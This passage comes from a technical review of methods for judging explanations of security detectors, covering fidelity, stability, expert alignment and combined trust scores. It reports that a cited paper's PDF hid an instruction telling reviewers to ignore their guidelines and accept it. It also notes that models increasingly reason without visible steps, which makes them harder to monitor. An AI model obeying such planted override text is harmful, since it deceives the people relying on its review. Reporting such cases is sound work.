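*PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025) applied both fidelity tests to KAIROS, a detector that represents a computer's activity as a graph. Processes, files and network addresses are the nodes, and events such as one process starting another are the links. KAIROS predicts the type of each event and treats the events it predicts badly as suspicious. The test case was an attack staged in 2018 for a US defence research programme, in which a web server started a command shell that sent data out. GNNExplainer, an existing method that searches for the links most important to a prediction, scored 0.82 on comprehensiveness and 0.15 on sufficiency.

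Dhanuka and Rastogi also removed links one at a time and reran the detector. Without the link from the web server to the shell, the anomaly score fell by 78% and the alert disappeared. Removing the shell's link to a suspicious file cut the score by 52%, and removing the shell's outside connection cut it by 41%. Removing two links that the explanation ranked low changed the score by only 3% and 1%. The three large drops add up to far more than 100%, so they are not separate shares of the score.

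These results are good, but they come from one attack on one computer. The paper also uses "sufficiency" in two opposite senses. The method description gives 0.8 as an example of a good score, but the results define sufficiency as a drop, so a low score such as 0.15 is good. Anyone comparing such scores between papers has to check the formula first.

A small drop can also come from a model whose output hardly changes whatever the input. *Beyond Fidelity* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested ten explanation methods on seven detectors of source-code vulnerabilities, along with a control that picked parts of the code at random. On real-world code, the random picks scored well on sufficiency but badly on comprehensiveness for the four detectors that represent code as a graph, because those detectors gave nearly the same output whichever parts were kept. A good sufficiency score therefore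 means little without a comprehensiveness score and a random control. The two low-ranked links in *PROVEX* serve as a small control of this kind.

Some explanation methods have an advantage because they resemble the test. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues, 2026) compared XSEC, a model designed to explain itself, with methods such as LIME and SHAP that explain a finished model. It used five datasets covering PDF and Windows malware, phishing websites and network attacks. The first test kept the features named in the explanation and scrambled the rest, and the second scrambled only the named features. The third copied the named features into an example from another class to see whether the verdict would change to match the class they came from. XSEC did best on three of the five datasets in the first test. Occlusion, which blanks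 out features and records how the output changes, did best in the second. That result is not surprising, since occlusion ranks features by nearly the same operation that the test performs.

A more basic problem is that altered inputs may be impossible. A connection that doesn't use TCP, one of the internet's main protocols, cannot carry TCP flags, and no connection's largest packet can be smaller than its average one. LIME, SHAP and fidelity tests may all create such impossible connections when they change features. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two detectors give the same outputs for all inputs that obey the rules, a method that uses only such inputs will explain both detectors identically. A method that also uses rule-breaking inputs can explain them differently, even though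 they would treat all real traffic alike. An attacker can use this difference to manipulate explanations.

El-Mahmoud and colleagues then compared ordinary LIME with a version whose samples they repaired to obey the rules, using four datasets and three kinds of classifier. They replaced highly ranked features with average values and measured how well the explanation's scores correlated with the changes in output. In 5 of the 12 comparisons the correlation changed sign, so the same test would have led to opposite conclusions about LIME. For neural networks, LIME's average fell from 0.28 to −0.07, while SHAP's barely changed, from 0.63 to 0.62, and SHAP ranked first both times. The repaired version also draws its samples differently, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the change comes from obeying the rules. Replacing features with averages could itself create impossible connections,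 and the researchers have not yet measured how often that happens, so neither figure for LIME is clearly right.

### Stability

Stability measures compare the top features of two explanations that ought to match. The simplest divides the number of shared features by the length of the lists. Jaccard similarity divides it by the number of different features that appear in either list:

Jaccard similarity = features in both lists ÷ features in at least one list

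Two lists of five that share four features score 0.8 on the first measure and 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67 on the second.

Changing only the random seed tests the explanation method by itself. LIME and some versions of SHAP draw random samples, so running them twice on one alert can produce two different lists of features. Shreekumar and colleagues ran each method with two seeds and compared the top ten features, a measure they took from *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* by Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2020). LIME's average overlap ranged from 0.116 to 0.560 across the five datasets, and SHAP's from 0.170 to 0.771. On PDF malware, two LIME explanations of the same file shared about one of their ten features on average.

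XSEC scored a perfect 1.0, as did all six of the other methods that involve no random step. Having no random step makes that score almost inevitable. XSEC's explanations can also vary less than those of most methods, because in training it learns ten typical patterns for each class, each with a fixed subset of features. To explain a verdict, it finds the patterns of the predicted class that best match the example and adds up their features, so every phishing verdict draws on the same ten subsets. A drawback of this design is that XSEC wrongly flagged 7.1% of legitimate websites as phishing, compared with 3.1% for an ordinary neural network, and extra false alarms matter a good deal when attacks are rare.

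A stability score applies only to the set-up in which it was measured. SHAP was very unstable in that comparison but perfectly repeatable in El-Mahmoud and colleagues' audit, which used fixed calculations. Ordinary LIME was also perfectly repeatable in 6 of the audit's 12 settings, but in those six, the version of LIME that obeyed protocol rules had an average stability score of only 0.575. Ordinary LIME's perfect repeatability depended on how it chose its samples and did not show that it had identified what drove the model's decisions.

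Changing the input slightly tests the model and the explanation method together. Tolay changed nine continuous features, such as the traffic rate, in about 100 network records, by amounts scaled to 1% of each feature's usual spread. A changed record counted only if the verdict stayed the same and the probability moved by no more than 5 percentage points. Tolay then explained each version with TreeSHAP, a fast form of SHAP for decision trees, and compared the top five features.

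| Model | Mean Jaccard similarity, 1% changes | Mean Jaccard similarity, 2% changes | Time for 5,000 explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.885 | 0.859 | 701 seconds |
| Decision tree | 0.866 | 0.822 | 5.6 seconds |
| XGBoost | 0.783 | 0.749 | 1.5 seconds |

When an explanation for XGBoost changed, it typically kept four of its five features, which an analyst would probably not mind. The random forest did slightly better but took more than 400 times as much computing time. In all three models, the sizes of the feature scores shifted more for attacks, where an analyst most needs the explanation, than for harmless traffic.

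If a record lies close to a point where the model starts using different features, a faithful explanation should change there, even if the verdict does not. Tolay's limit on the change in probability makes such cases less likely but does not rule them out.

Explanation methods can also disagree about the reasons for a single verdict. *Can We Trust Your Explanations?* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2020) applied five methods to one Android app that a classifier had called malware. LIME counted the app's permission to read text messages as evidence for the verdict, while SHAP counted it as the strongest evidence against. The rules that two other methods gave as explanations had no features in common. An analyst who saw only one of these explanations could not tell from it that the methods disagreed.

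El-Mahmoud and colleagues still found disagreement when they compared feature rankings across 66 pairs of set-ups on each dataset. The average correlations were only 0.26 to 0.31, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Many of those pairs involve different classifiers, which may rely on different features. But when LIME and SHAP explained the same neural network on one dataset, their rankings had a correlation of −0.14.

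### Domain alignment

To measure domain alignment, someone first has to write down which features an expert would expect for each type of attack. Alquliti, Karafili and Kang (2025), in *Evaluating Explanation Quality in X-IDS Using Feature Alignment Metrics*, compare the explanation with that list using three formulas:

- Precision = features in both ÷ features in the explanation
- Recall = features in both ÷ features on the expert list
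- F1 = 2 × features in both ÷ (features in the explanation + features on the expert list)

If the port-scan explanation has three features, and all three are on an expert list of five, precision is 3 ÷ 3 = 1, recall is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6, and F1 is 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75.

Alquliti and colleagues built their lists from two public catalogues by MITRE, a US non-profit: ATT&CK, which describes attackers' techniques, and D3FEND, which describes defences. They then used SHAP to explain three network detectors. This table gives the average precision for the top 5, 10, 20 and 40 features:

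| Detector | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep neural network | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| CNN-BiLSTM (a hybrid neural network) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Random forest | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

Even the best detector had only one or two expected features among its top five. A well-aligned explanation lists the expected features first, so precision should fall as the list gets longer. Precision fell only for the deep neural network. The other two detectors' rows are nearly flat, as they would be if the features were in random order, so on average their explanations did not put the expected features near the top.

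Low scores may be due to flaws in the expert lists. Two attack types, infiltration and bots, scored zero on recall because their lists contained no features. Alquliti and colleagues acknowledge that the lists may miss relevant indicators or fit the dataset badly, and suggest revising them with feedback from users. Expert lists also favour known attacks. If a detector detected a new technique from a sign that wasn't on the list, its explanation would score badly even if it was correct and useful.

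The patch that fixes a vulnerability in code can provide a more objective reference for judging explanations. Cheng and colleagues describe a detector that correctly identified a vulnerable function in tcpdump, a program that records network traffic. None of five explanation methods highlighted the line that the programmers later changed to fix it. In a larger test on artificial code samples, GNNExplainer scored between 74% and 92% on fidelity for one detector, but its explanations covered only 7% to 64% of the lines that trigger the vulnerabilities. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, since an explanation that highlights one line cannot cover three. But most of the methods still covered far fewer of these lines than explanations of that length could have.

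### When the measures conflict

The same flaw can make an explanation do well on one measure and badly on another. A tool that gave "many connections, short duration, few successful logins" as the explanation for every alert would have perfect stability and, on port scans, excellent domain alignment. But its explanations would not depend on the alert or the model, and a removal test would show this on the first alert that the detector raised for some other reason.

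The opposite conflict arises when a model has learned a spurious pattern. In one of the datasets that Shreekumar and colleagues used, most harmless traffic has a minimum "time to live" of 31, while malicious traffic often has higher values. This number limits how many network devices a packet may pass through and has no general connection with attacks. XSEC learned the pattern and classified a harmless connection with a value of 254 as malicious, listing that value among its top features. A good explanation of this model should look wrong to an expert, and a method that replaced the odd feature with a sensible one would hide the fault.

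For two correctly classified examples, XSEC ranked this feature in its top three, while SHAP ranked it 8th and 10th and LIME ranked it 10th and 31st. Shreekumar and colleagues treat this as a point in XSEC's favour, but it is weak evidence because LIME and SHAP were explaining a different neural network, which may have relied on the feature less.

Cheng and colleagues found signs that vulnerability detectors also learn quirks of their training data. When the researchers repaired vulnerable code by hand, the detectors still classified much of it as vulnerable, but they raised fewer false alarms on repairs that were already in the dataset. An explanation that misses the faulty line may therefore still describe the detector accurately.

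Fidelity and domain alignment are most informative when read together:

| | Features an expert expects | Features an expert does not expect |
|---|---|---|
| High fidelity | The model used sensible evidence, though the verdict may still be wrong | The model may have learned a quirk, or the expert list may be incomplete |
| Low fidelity | The list looks reassuring but does not describe the model | The list reveals little about the model |

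A weighted sum of the measures can give the same total to explanations that call for different responses. A high-fidelity explanation with strange features is a reason to inspect the detector, but low fidelity is a reason to replace the explanation method.

Even an explanation in the best cell of the table can accompany a false alarm, as the inventory software's scan showed. Dhanuka and Rastogi encountered a similar case when KAIROS flagged unusual but harmless activity. The explanation accurately reported which events the model had flagged as unusual, and Dhanuka and Rastogi warn that it might seem to justify the false alarm. They also suggest that an analyst could use it to spot the mistake, for example by recognising routine maintenance. That would depend on the analyst's knowledge of the system, which none of these measures covers.

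A quality score would be most useful to an analyst if wrong verdicts tended to come with worse explanations. Most of these studies could not have detected such a difference. Cheng and colleagues scored explanations only for vulnerabilities the detector had correctly found, and Alquliti and colleagues averaged their scores over attacks the detector had correctly classified. Tolay's sample contained only three missed attacks for each model, too few to compare. A high average score shows that a method usually describes the model well, but not that a low score on one alert means that alert's verdict is more likely to be wrong.

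### Explanations written by language models

A language model that classifies an email as phishing can also write out its reasons, which are called a rationale. A rationale is plausible if readers find it convincing, but it has fidelity only if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the verdict. A rationale can be plausible without having fidelity because language models learn to write from human text, in which people explain a phishing verdict by pointing to a misspelled web address or an urgent demand for money. A model can imitate such explanations regardless of what produced its own verdict.

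Reader ratings mostly measure how plausible an explanation is. For example, analysts preferred PAIEL's explanations to a plain LLM's, but they did not test whether either described how a detector had produced its result.

Removal tests also work on rationales. Suppose a model gives an email a 94% chance of being phishing and says that the sender's address is misspelled. A tester corrects the spelling, and the probability falls only to 92%, so comprehensiveness is 0.02. The tester then restores the misspelling and deletes a line about a delivery company, which the rationale does not mention, and the probability falls to 35%. The rationale describes the email correctly, and an expert would agree with it, but it omits the line that most affected the model's output. If the organisation receives many genuine delivery notices, this omission hides a likely source of false alarms.

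Duplicate evidence complicates this test, as it does the others. An email with five obvious signs of phishing may keep its high score when the tester removes any one of them, even if the model used all five. The tester should therefore also remove combinations of signs and compare the effect with that of removing other passages of similar length.

Some models write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. But the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The written steps may therefore leave out part of the computation behind a verdict, even when each step is correct.

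Other tools use a language model only to turn a separate detector's SHAP scores into sentences. A tester can check whether the text mentions the highest-scoring features and correctly reports whether each one raised or lowered the probability. The scores need a separate fidelity test, because text that reports them accurately will still mislead analysts if the scores are misleading. Fluent prose can also make misleading scores harder to notice. An analyst who sees an obscure network field at the top of a chart may be puzzled enough to check it, but a language model may supply a plausible reason why that field indicates an attack.

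## How are confidence and explanation quality combined into one trust score?

Suppose the port-scan detector's 87% confidence is calibrated, but its explanation scores only 0.40 out of 1 in quality tests. An analyst with forty alerts waiting would find it easier to act on one number than on two conflicting ones. To combine them, a designer has to decide how much a weak explanation should lower the trust score of a high-confidence alert.

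### Sums, products and minimums

With C for confidence and Q for explanation quality, the simplest rules are:

- Weighted sum: T = w × C + (1 − w) × Q
- Product: T = C × Q
- Minimum: T = the smaller of C and Q

| Alert | C | Q | Weighted sum (w = 0.5) | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port scan | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.635 | 0.348 | 0.40 |
| Malware | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.625 | 0.385 | 0.55 |

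The weighted sum ranks the port scan first because its high confidence makes up for its poor explanation. The other two rules rank the malware alert first.

None of these results is a probability, even if C was one, so nobody should compare them with a cost-based threshold. An alert with a 20% chance of being an attack is well above the 9.1% threshold from the earlier example. But if the tool multiplies that 20% by an explanation quality of 0.40, the score drops to 8% and the tool closes the alert, even though the chance of an attack is still 20%. For a "harmless" verdict, the same multiplication errs on the safe side, because less trust in the verdict means more checking.

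The two inputs can also overlap. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's predicted probability after removing the features the explanation names, so it cannot exceed the original probability. An alert with 55% confidence can have a comprehensiveness of at most 0.55, however good its explanation, so adding comprehensiveness to confidence partly counts confidence twice.

*Risk Averse Alert Prioritization for IDS Using Subnormal Gaussian Fuzzy Models* (2026), which ranks alerts from intrusion detection systems (IDS), in effect applies a minimum rule, though without explanation quality. It takes the detector's F1 on each type of attack, smoothed to allow for small samples, and caps it at the probability for the individual alert. If the detector's F1 on port scans is 0.60, a port-scan alert at 87% counts as 0.60. New types of attack start at 0.50. Comparing these two numbers makes sense because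 both concern how well the detector detects, whereas explanation quality concerns how well another program has described the detector.

### Vetoes

A veto leaves confidence unchanged and uses explanation quality only to decide who handles the alert:

If Q is below a set minimum, send the alert to a person. Otherwise, act on C.

With a minimum of 0.50, the port-scan alert goes to an analyst, who still sees 87%. The veto makes a difference only when software would otherwise act without an analyst, such as by closing an alert or blocking a machine.

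The safety override in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* has a similar form, but it responds to uncertain probabilities. Chowdhury and Tanvir deliberately left explanations out of the rule. Their framework can show SHAP or LIME output beside an alert, but only as context, because people can trust a model too much when it merely seems interpretable.

A veto based on stability could also flag the wrong cases. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) compared repeated explanations of confident predictions (probabilities of at least 90% or at most 10%) with those of uncertain ones (40% to 60%). Explanations of uncertain predictions generally varied more. But for some confident predictions, the feature rankings differed between runs about as much as random rankings would, or more. According to the paper, this happens because the features' shares can be so small and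 close together that slight fluctuations reorder them. A veto would send such cases to a person even when the verdict was sound.

### Rules that act on the content of explanations

A SOC can also use what explanations reveal to change its alert rules. For example, if many false alarms have traffic volume at the top of their explanations, it might adopt this rule:

If traffic volume contributes most to the verdict and the connection otherwise looks normal, escalate only when C is at least 0.80.

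Almufarreh, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing cybersecurity with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tried this approach on the UNSW-NB15 network records. They used SHAP and LIME to explain a random forest's classifications and found that false alarms often came from short connections that carried a lot of data. They then applied predefined changes, including replacing the usual escalation threshold of 0.5 with one chosen on validation data. They report that the false positive rate fell from 18% to 6%.

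The study does not show that explanations produced this improvement. Raising a threshold reduces false alarms even if no one looks at an explanation, and Almufarreh and colleagues did not compare their method with ordinary threshold tuning. They defined three conditions (no explanations, explanations alone, and explanations followed by changes) but reported only the overall result. They also did not measure how many attacks the detector caught before and after the change, so it may have missed more attacks afterward. No analysts took part, and fixed rules simulated their decisions. The researchers acknowledge all of these limits.

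The starting figure of 18% is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Normal traffic makes up 65% of the data, so an 18% false positive rate would make at least 11.7% of all verdicts wrong. But the random forest's reported accuracy is 95.3%, which means only 4.7% of its verdicts were wrong.

### Discounting in subjective logic

Subjective logic is a version of probability theory that keeps track of how much evidence lies behind a judgement. It represents an opinion as belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. As *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014) describes it, supporting evidence determines belief, opposing evidence determines disbelief, and more evidence of either kind reduces uncertainty. With r supporting and s opposing observations, the usual formulas are:

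- b = r ÷ (r + s + 2)
- d = s ÷ (r + s + 2)
- u = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

Suppose analysts have checked ten earlier alerts like the port scan, and eight were real attacks. Then b = 8 ÷ 12 = 0.667, d = 2 ÷ 12 = 0.167 and u = 2 ÷ 12 = 0.167. If 80 out of 100 had been real attacks, the proportion would be the same, but the uncertainty u would be only 0.02.

Discounting weakens an opinion that comes from a doubtful source. In the formula given by *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026), the listener multiplies the source's belief and disbelief by the listener's own belief in the source, and the remainder becomes uncertainty. As an illustration, let explanation quality play the part of belief in the source, with a value of 0.6:

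- b = 0.6 × 0.667 = 0.4
- d = 0.6 × 0.167 = 0.1
- u = 1 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.5

This method lowers disbelief as well as belief when the explanation is poor, so unlike a product, it does not treat a poor explanation as evidence that the alert is false. The probability that an alert is real equals belief plus the base rate times the uncertainty. In the queue where 9% of alerts are real, the port scan's probability falls from 68% to 44.5%. A worse explanation would move it closer to 9%, the probability for an alert about which nothing else is known.

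Discounting by 0.6 makes the ten checked alerts count as only two, rather than six, because 1.6 supporting and 0.4 opposing observations would produce the same opinion (0.4 belief, 0.1 disbelief and 0.5 uncertainty).

Researchers have used subjective logic in security and machine learning, but for sources other than explanations. *A non-biased trust model for wireless mesh networks* (2017) describes discounting what one network node reports about another and merging the opinions of several misbehaviour detectors. *PaTAS* (2025) applies discounting to neural networks. The analogy with explanations is weak. A node that often sends false reports should be believed less, but a poor LIME explanation of the port-scan detector doesn't change the fact that eight of the ten earlier alerts were real attacks.

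### A published score for stability and fidelity

Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, use a weighted sum of two ratings of an explanation:

T = α × R + β × F, where α + β = 1

R is stability and F is fidelity, each with a default weight of 0.5. T does not include the model's confidence, so it measures the quality of the explanation, not the verdict. The researchers tested the score on food-security data from Madagascar, with 253 records, 83 features and four levels of chronic malnutrition. They trained a random forest, XGBoost and a neural network, each in an original and a regularised version (constrained to avoid fitting its training data too closely), and explained all six models with SHAP and LIME.

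To measure fidelity, they replaced an explanation's top features with average values and compared the model's output f before and after. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the printed formula is:

F = 1 − |f before − f after| ÷ |f before|

The formula gives an F near 1 when removing the features barely changes the prediction, which is the opposite of the text's description. If the output falls from 0.90 to 0.30, F = 1 − 0.60 ÷ 0.90 = 0.33, but if it falls only to 0.89, F = 0.99. The comprehensiveness measure that Dhanuka and Rastogi used correctly gives a higher score when the removal changes the prediction more.

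The published numbers are consistent with the formula. For the neural network explained by LIME, removing three features gives an F of 0.984, and removing 82 gives 0.734. Ralinirina and colleagues conclude that LIME's top three features are important to the network, but according to their formula, removing those features changed its output by less than 2% on average.

This mistake affects which explanation method scores higher. For the neural network, LIME has a trust score of 0.812 and SHAP has 0.729. If 1 − F replaces F, so that larger changes raise the trust score, SHAP has 0.47 and LIME has 0.43.

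The results also show that a summed score can hide a defect. For some XGBoost predictions, SHAP gave every feature a score of zero, so the stability formula could not be computed. The researchers fixed this by adding a tiny constant to every score before converting the scores to shares. An all-zero explanation then gives each of the 83 features an equal share. If the explanation of the altered record is also all zeros, the two match exactly and count as perfectly stable.

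XGBoost with SHAP had a fidelity of 0.620 and a stability of 0.978, the highest stability of all twelve pairings. Some of its explanations were empty, yet its total of 0.799 ranked third among the six pairings that used the original models. Correcting the direction of F would not solve this problem, because the pairing would then rank first among all twelve.

Fidelity for XGBoost was the same whether the researchers removed 3 features or 82. They attribute this to the model's overconfidence. XGBoost may instead have relied on very few features, all of which SHAP ranked in its top three. Removing three random features as a control would help show which account is right.

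Changing the weights also changes the ranking. At α = 0.8, XGBoost with SHAP moves from third to first among the original models, with 0.906 against 0.881 for the random forest with SHAP. Ralinirina and colleagues suggest raising α above 0.5 for non-technical staff, who may be the least likely to notice that an explanation is empty. They acknowledge that no weights are correct everywhere.

### A published score for agreement with official definitions

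Mirtaheri, Majd and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Trust-Aware Software Vulnerability Scoring via Explainable Feature Alignment*, measure a kind of domain alignment. Security teams rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), whose eight base metrics include whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network and whether a user has to do something first. The researchers trained a separate BERT language model to predict each metric from a written description of the flaw. They then scored each model's explanations in four steps:

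1. Integrated Gradients, a feature-attribution method, gives each word in the description a share of the prediction.
2. The program represents the important words and the official CVSS definition as vectors, and calculates how similar they are on a scale from −1 to 1.
3. It selects the words with unusually high similarity. The paper's formula for the cut-off simplifies to the third quartile plus one standard deviation.
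4. It combines the selected words with the full set:

Trust = α × S_t + β × S_all × (1 − δ_t ÷ δ_all)

S_t is the average similarity of the selected words, and S_all is the average for all the important words. δ_t and δ_all are the corresponding standard deviations. The program calculates α and β automatically from these four numbers. If S_t = 0.80, S_all = 0.50, δ_t = 0.05 and δ_all = 0.20, then α is 0.865, β is 0.135 and the score is 0.74, or 74 in the paper's units. The best matches dominate the score, so a model could rely on many irrelevant words and still score well if a few others closely match the definition.

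The main experiment compared models trained on full descriptions from the US National Vulnerability Database with models trained on descriptions with the most important keywords deleted. The accuracy figures below are for the whole metric, and the trust scores are for one of its possible values.

| Metric and value | Accuracy, full text | Accuracy, keywords deleted | Trust score, full text | Trust score, keywords deleted |
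|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector: network | 0.904 | 0.89 | 70.21 | 25.07 |
| User interaction: required | 0.901 | 0.93 | 75.36 | 53.80 |
| Confidentiality: high | 0.840 | 0.83 | 89.57 | 13.86 |

Across all 22 values in the paper, the average trust score fell from about 68 to 30. Mirtaheri and colleagues conclude that a model can stay accurate while relying on patterns that have little to do with the CVSS definitions.

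Deleting the keywords nearly guarantees this drop, although some synonyms could have survived. The high scores on the full text show that the words important to the models were similar to the definitions, and the researchers deleted words of that kind. A human expert who rated the shortened descriptions correctly would also have had fewer matching words to point to. The drop therefore reflects the shortened text more than the models' reasoning. A stronger test would leave the descriptions intact and compare two equally accurate models, one of them trained to rely on an irrelevant cue such as the vendor's name.

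The experiment shows that the keywords were not necessary for accurate predictions, and the models did better on user interaction without them. This makes it doubtful that a low score signals a wrong prediction. The paper says the score reliably identifies cases for human review, but it does not compare the scores of correct and incorrect predictions. The published PDF also contains an instruction for reviewers to ignore their guidelines and accept the paper. Whoever added it, the instruction makes the paper's conference acceptance weaker evidence of its quality.

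### A published index for phishing detectors

Ganiuly and Smaiyl (2025), in *Trustworthiness Calibration Framework for Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, propose the Trustworthiness Calibration Index (TCI). It subtracts three weighted penalties from 1:

TCI = 1 − [0.5 × ECE + 0.2 × V + 0.3 × (1 − R)]

ECE is the expected calibration error, V is the variation in F1 over five runs, and R is the share of emails that get the same verdict after a program rewords them. A detector with ECE = 0.04, V = 0.01 and R = 0.90 has a TCI of 1 − (0.020 + 0.002 + 0.030) = 0.948. If its ECE rises to 0.14, meaning its confidence is off by 14 percentage points on average, the TCI falls only to 0.898. The paper does not justify its choice of weights.

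Ganiuly and Smaiyl compared three older language models on five collections of emails. GPT-4 did best overall, followed by LLaMA-3-8B and DeBERTa-v3-base. When emails were heavily reworded, 84% of GPT-4's verdicts stayed the same, compared with 79% for LLaMA-3-8B and 75% for DeBERTa-v3-base. This is useful for choosing a model, since phishers can easily reword an email.

The TCI has no term for explanations or accuracy. A program that calls every email phishing with 50% confidence would score a perfect 1 on a test set where half the emails are phishing, because its confidence is perfectly calibrated, its F1 never varies and rewording never changes its verdict. Ganiuly and Smaiyl report F1 separately, which would expose such a program, but the TCI alone would not. The TCI also gives a detector one value for all its emails, so it cannot help a user decide which verdict to doubt.

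### A published index of explanation stability

Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, rate explanations of individual predictions with the Credibility Index via Explanation Stability (CIES). Their program slightly alters the input 20 times, explains each version and measures how far the features' scores move:

CIES = 1 − average weighted change ÷ weighted size of the original explanation

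The index cannot go below 0. The top-ranked feature gets the most weight, the second gets half as much, the third gets a third as much, and so on.

In the earlier SHAP example, the number of connections had a share of 53.5 points and duration had 23.5. With only two features, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, so the weighted size is 2/3 × 53.5 + 1/3 × 23.5 = 43.5. If the altered inputs moved each share by an average of 10 points, the weighted change would be 10, and CIES would be 1 − 10 ÷ 43.5 = 0.77.

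The researchers tested CIES on data about customers leaving a telephone company, credit risk and employees quitting. They found no systematic relationship between F1 and CIES, and models with nearly the same F1 could differ by more than 20 points in CIES. On the employee data, adding artificial examples of people who quit raised the LightGBM model's F1 from 0.375 to 0.448 but lowered its average CIES from 0.936 to 0.700. Văduva and colleagues reasonably infer that accuracy and stability need to be measured separately, but the same finding means that CIES is a poor guide to how well a model predicts.

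They also compared CIES with a version that weights all features equally and found a statistically significant difference in all 24 set-ups. They describe this as superior discriminative power, but the test did not compare correct and incorrect predictions, so it shows only that the two formulas produce different numbers.

CIES also overlaps with a simpler measure, the stability of the prediction. In random forests, the two shared about 52% of their variance, compared with 11% to 20% in the other models. A high CIES may therefore partly reflect how little the prediction changes when the input changes slightly.

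### The case for a single number

A single score is useful for comparison and audit. Ralinirina and colleagues argue that it makes models and explanation methods easier to compare, and that explicit weights make the trade-off between stability and fidelity visible. An auditor with twelve pairings of model and explanation method could use the score to decide which to examine first. A SOC that calculated the same score every month could notice that a software update had made its explanations less stable.

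For these purposes, keeping the weights constant matters more than making them ideal, and the score does not have to indicate whether a particular alert is right. Auditors would still need the component scores, because a total of 0.799 looks respectable, while a stability of 0.978 with a fidelity of 0.620 might prompt someone to check the explanations and find that some are empty.

### Are low-scoring verdicts wrong more often?

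For a combined score to help analysts with individual alerts, low-scoring verdicts should be wrong more often than their confidence alone predicts. Suppose a SOC takes 1,000 investigated alerts, all with a confidence of about 87%, and splits them into a half with better explanations and a half with worse ones. If 435 of the 500 verdicts are right in each half, explanation quality adds no information beyond confidence. If 465 are right in the better half and 405 in the worse half, it adds useful information, and the SOC can use those results to set the probabilities at 93% and 81%, without choosing weights for a sum of confidence and explanation quality.

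None of the papers behind the four published scores ran this check. Ralinirina and colleagues could hardly have run it, because they audited only 30 test records and most of their models made almost no mistakes. The check cannot be run on the TCI, because it gives all of a detector's verdicts the same value.

In the closest test from security, *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, Biswas (2026) examined deepfake detectors on fake faces from 20 image generators. To measure the fidelity of the explanations, Biswas divided each image into 64 squares, removed them one at a time and checked whether the squares that the explanation ranked highest changed the detector's output most. Across the generators, fidelity correlated at 0.94 with the detector's ability to tell real from fake. When the detector could not recognise a generator's images, its explanations were unrelated to what affected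 its output.

Fidelity was also lower for generators on which the detector's confidence was badly calibrated, but this link weakened considerably once Biswas accounted for how well the detector performed on each generator. Poor explanations therefore indicated a problem with a generator's images as a group, mostly because the detector performed badly on that group. Biswas did not test whether, among images with the same confidence, those with worse explanations were more often misclassified.

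The paper compared confidence with other ways of choosing which images to leave to a person, but not with fidelity. One method used how widely the detector's outputs varied within a batch of images from the same generator. With one of the weaker detectors, accepting the 40% of images rated safest by this method gave an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 20.6% when the images were chosen by confidence. With the strongest detector, confidence did better.

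Evidence from outside security suggests that explanations can help predict errors. *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?* (2021) trained a second model to judge whether a question-answering system's answers were right, using confidence and features of LIME explanations. The score measured the quality of the accepted answers as the system accepted more of them. In one setting, confidence alone scored 85.0 and the second model scored 94.5. A version that used properties of the words without LIME scored 91.5, so much of the gain did not depend on explanations.

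That experiment used the content of explanations, such as which kinds of words had influenced an answer, rather than a rating of their quality. Similarly, knowing that traffic volume caused a port-scan alert may help predict whether it is a false alarm, even if the explanation's fidelity does not.

*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) used explanation size, meaning how much of an image was needed to guarantee its classification, to detect classification errors. On 500 correct and 500 incorrect classifications from each of two image datasets, size was competitive with confidence. If both detect the same errors, though, combining them gains little. The paper also trained error detectors on the two measures together, which comes closer to testing a combined trust score.

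Malware researchers test a score by using it to rank a detector's verdicts, accepting only the top few per cent and counting the errors among them. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) did this with two scores for the same set of verdicts from a method called CADE. One score was the classifier's ordinary confidence and the other was based on distance from typical examples. Among the top 1% of verdicts under each score, the error rate was 9.5% for confidence and 16.8% for distance. Both were worse than choosing verdicts at random, which would have given an error rate of 8.1%.

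## How much should an explanation change a person's trust?

The quality scores described so far compare an explanation with the model or with an expert's list, but an analyst needs the explanation to help decide whether the system's verdict is right. For that decision, the explanation is evidence, and Bayes' theorem shows how much it should count.

### Explanations as evidence

Suppose a detector is right about 80% of alerts of a certain kind. The analyst finds the explanation convincing for 90% of the right verdicts and 60% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 alerts:

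| Explanation | Verdict right | Verdict wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing | 72 | 12 | 86% |
| Unconvincing | 8 | 8 | 50% |

A convincing explanation should therefore raise the analyst's trust from 80% to 86%, and an unconvincing one should lower it to 50%. The general rule is easiest to write in odds:

odds after = odds before × [P(convincing | right) ÷ P(convincing | wrong)]

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. For a convincing explanation it is 90 ÷ 60 = 1.5, which turns odds of 4 to 1 into 6 to 1. For an unconvincing explanation it is 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25, which turns 4 to 1 into 1 to 1. If explanations looked convincing for 90% of right verdicts and 90% of wrong ones, the ratio would be 1 and the analyst should stay at 80% whatever the explanation looked like.

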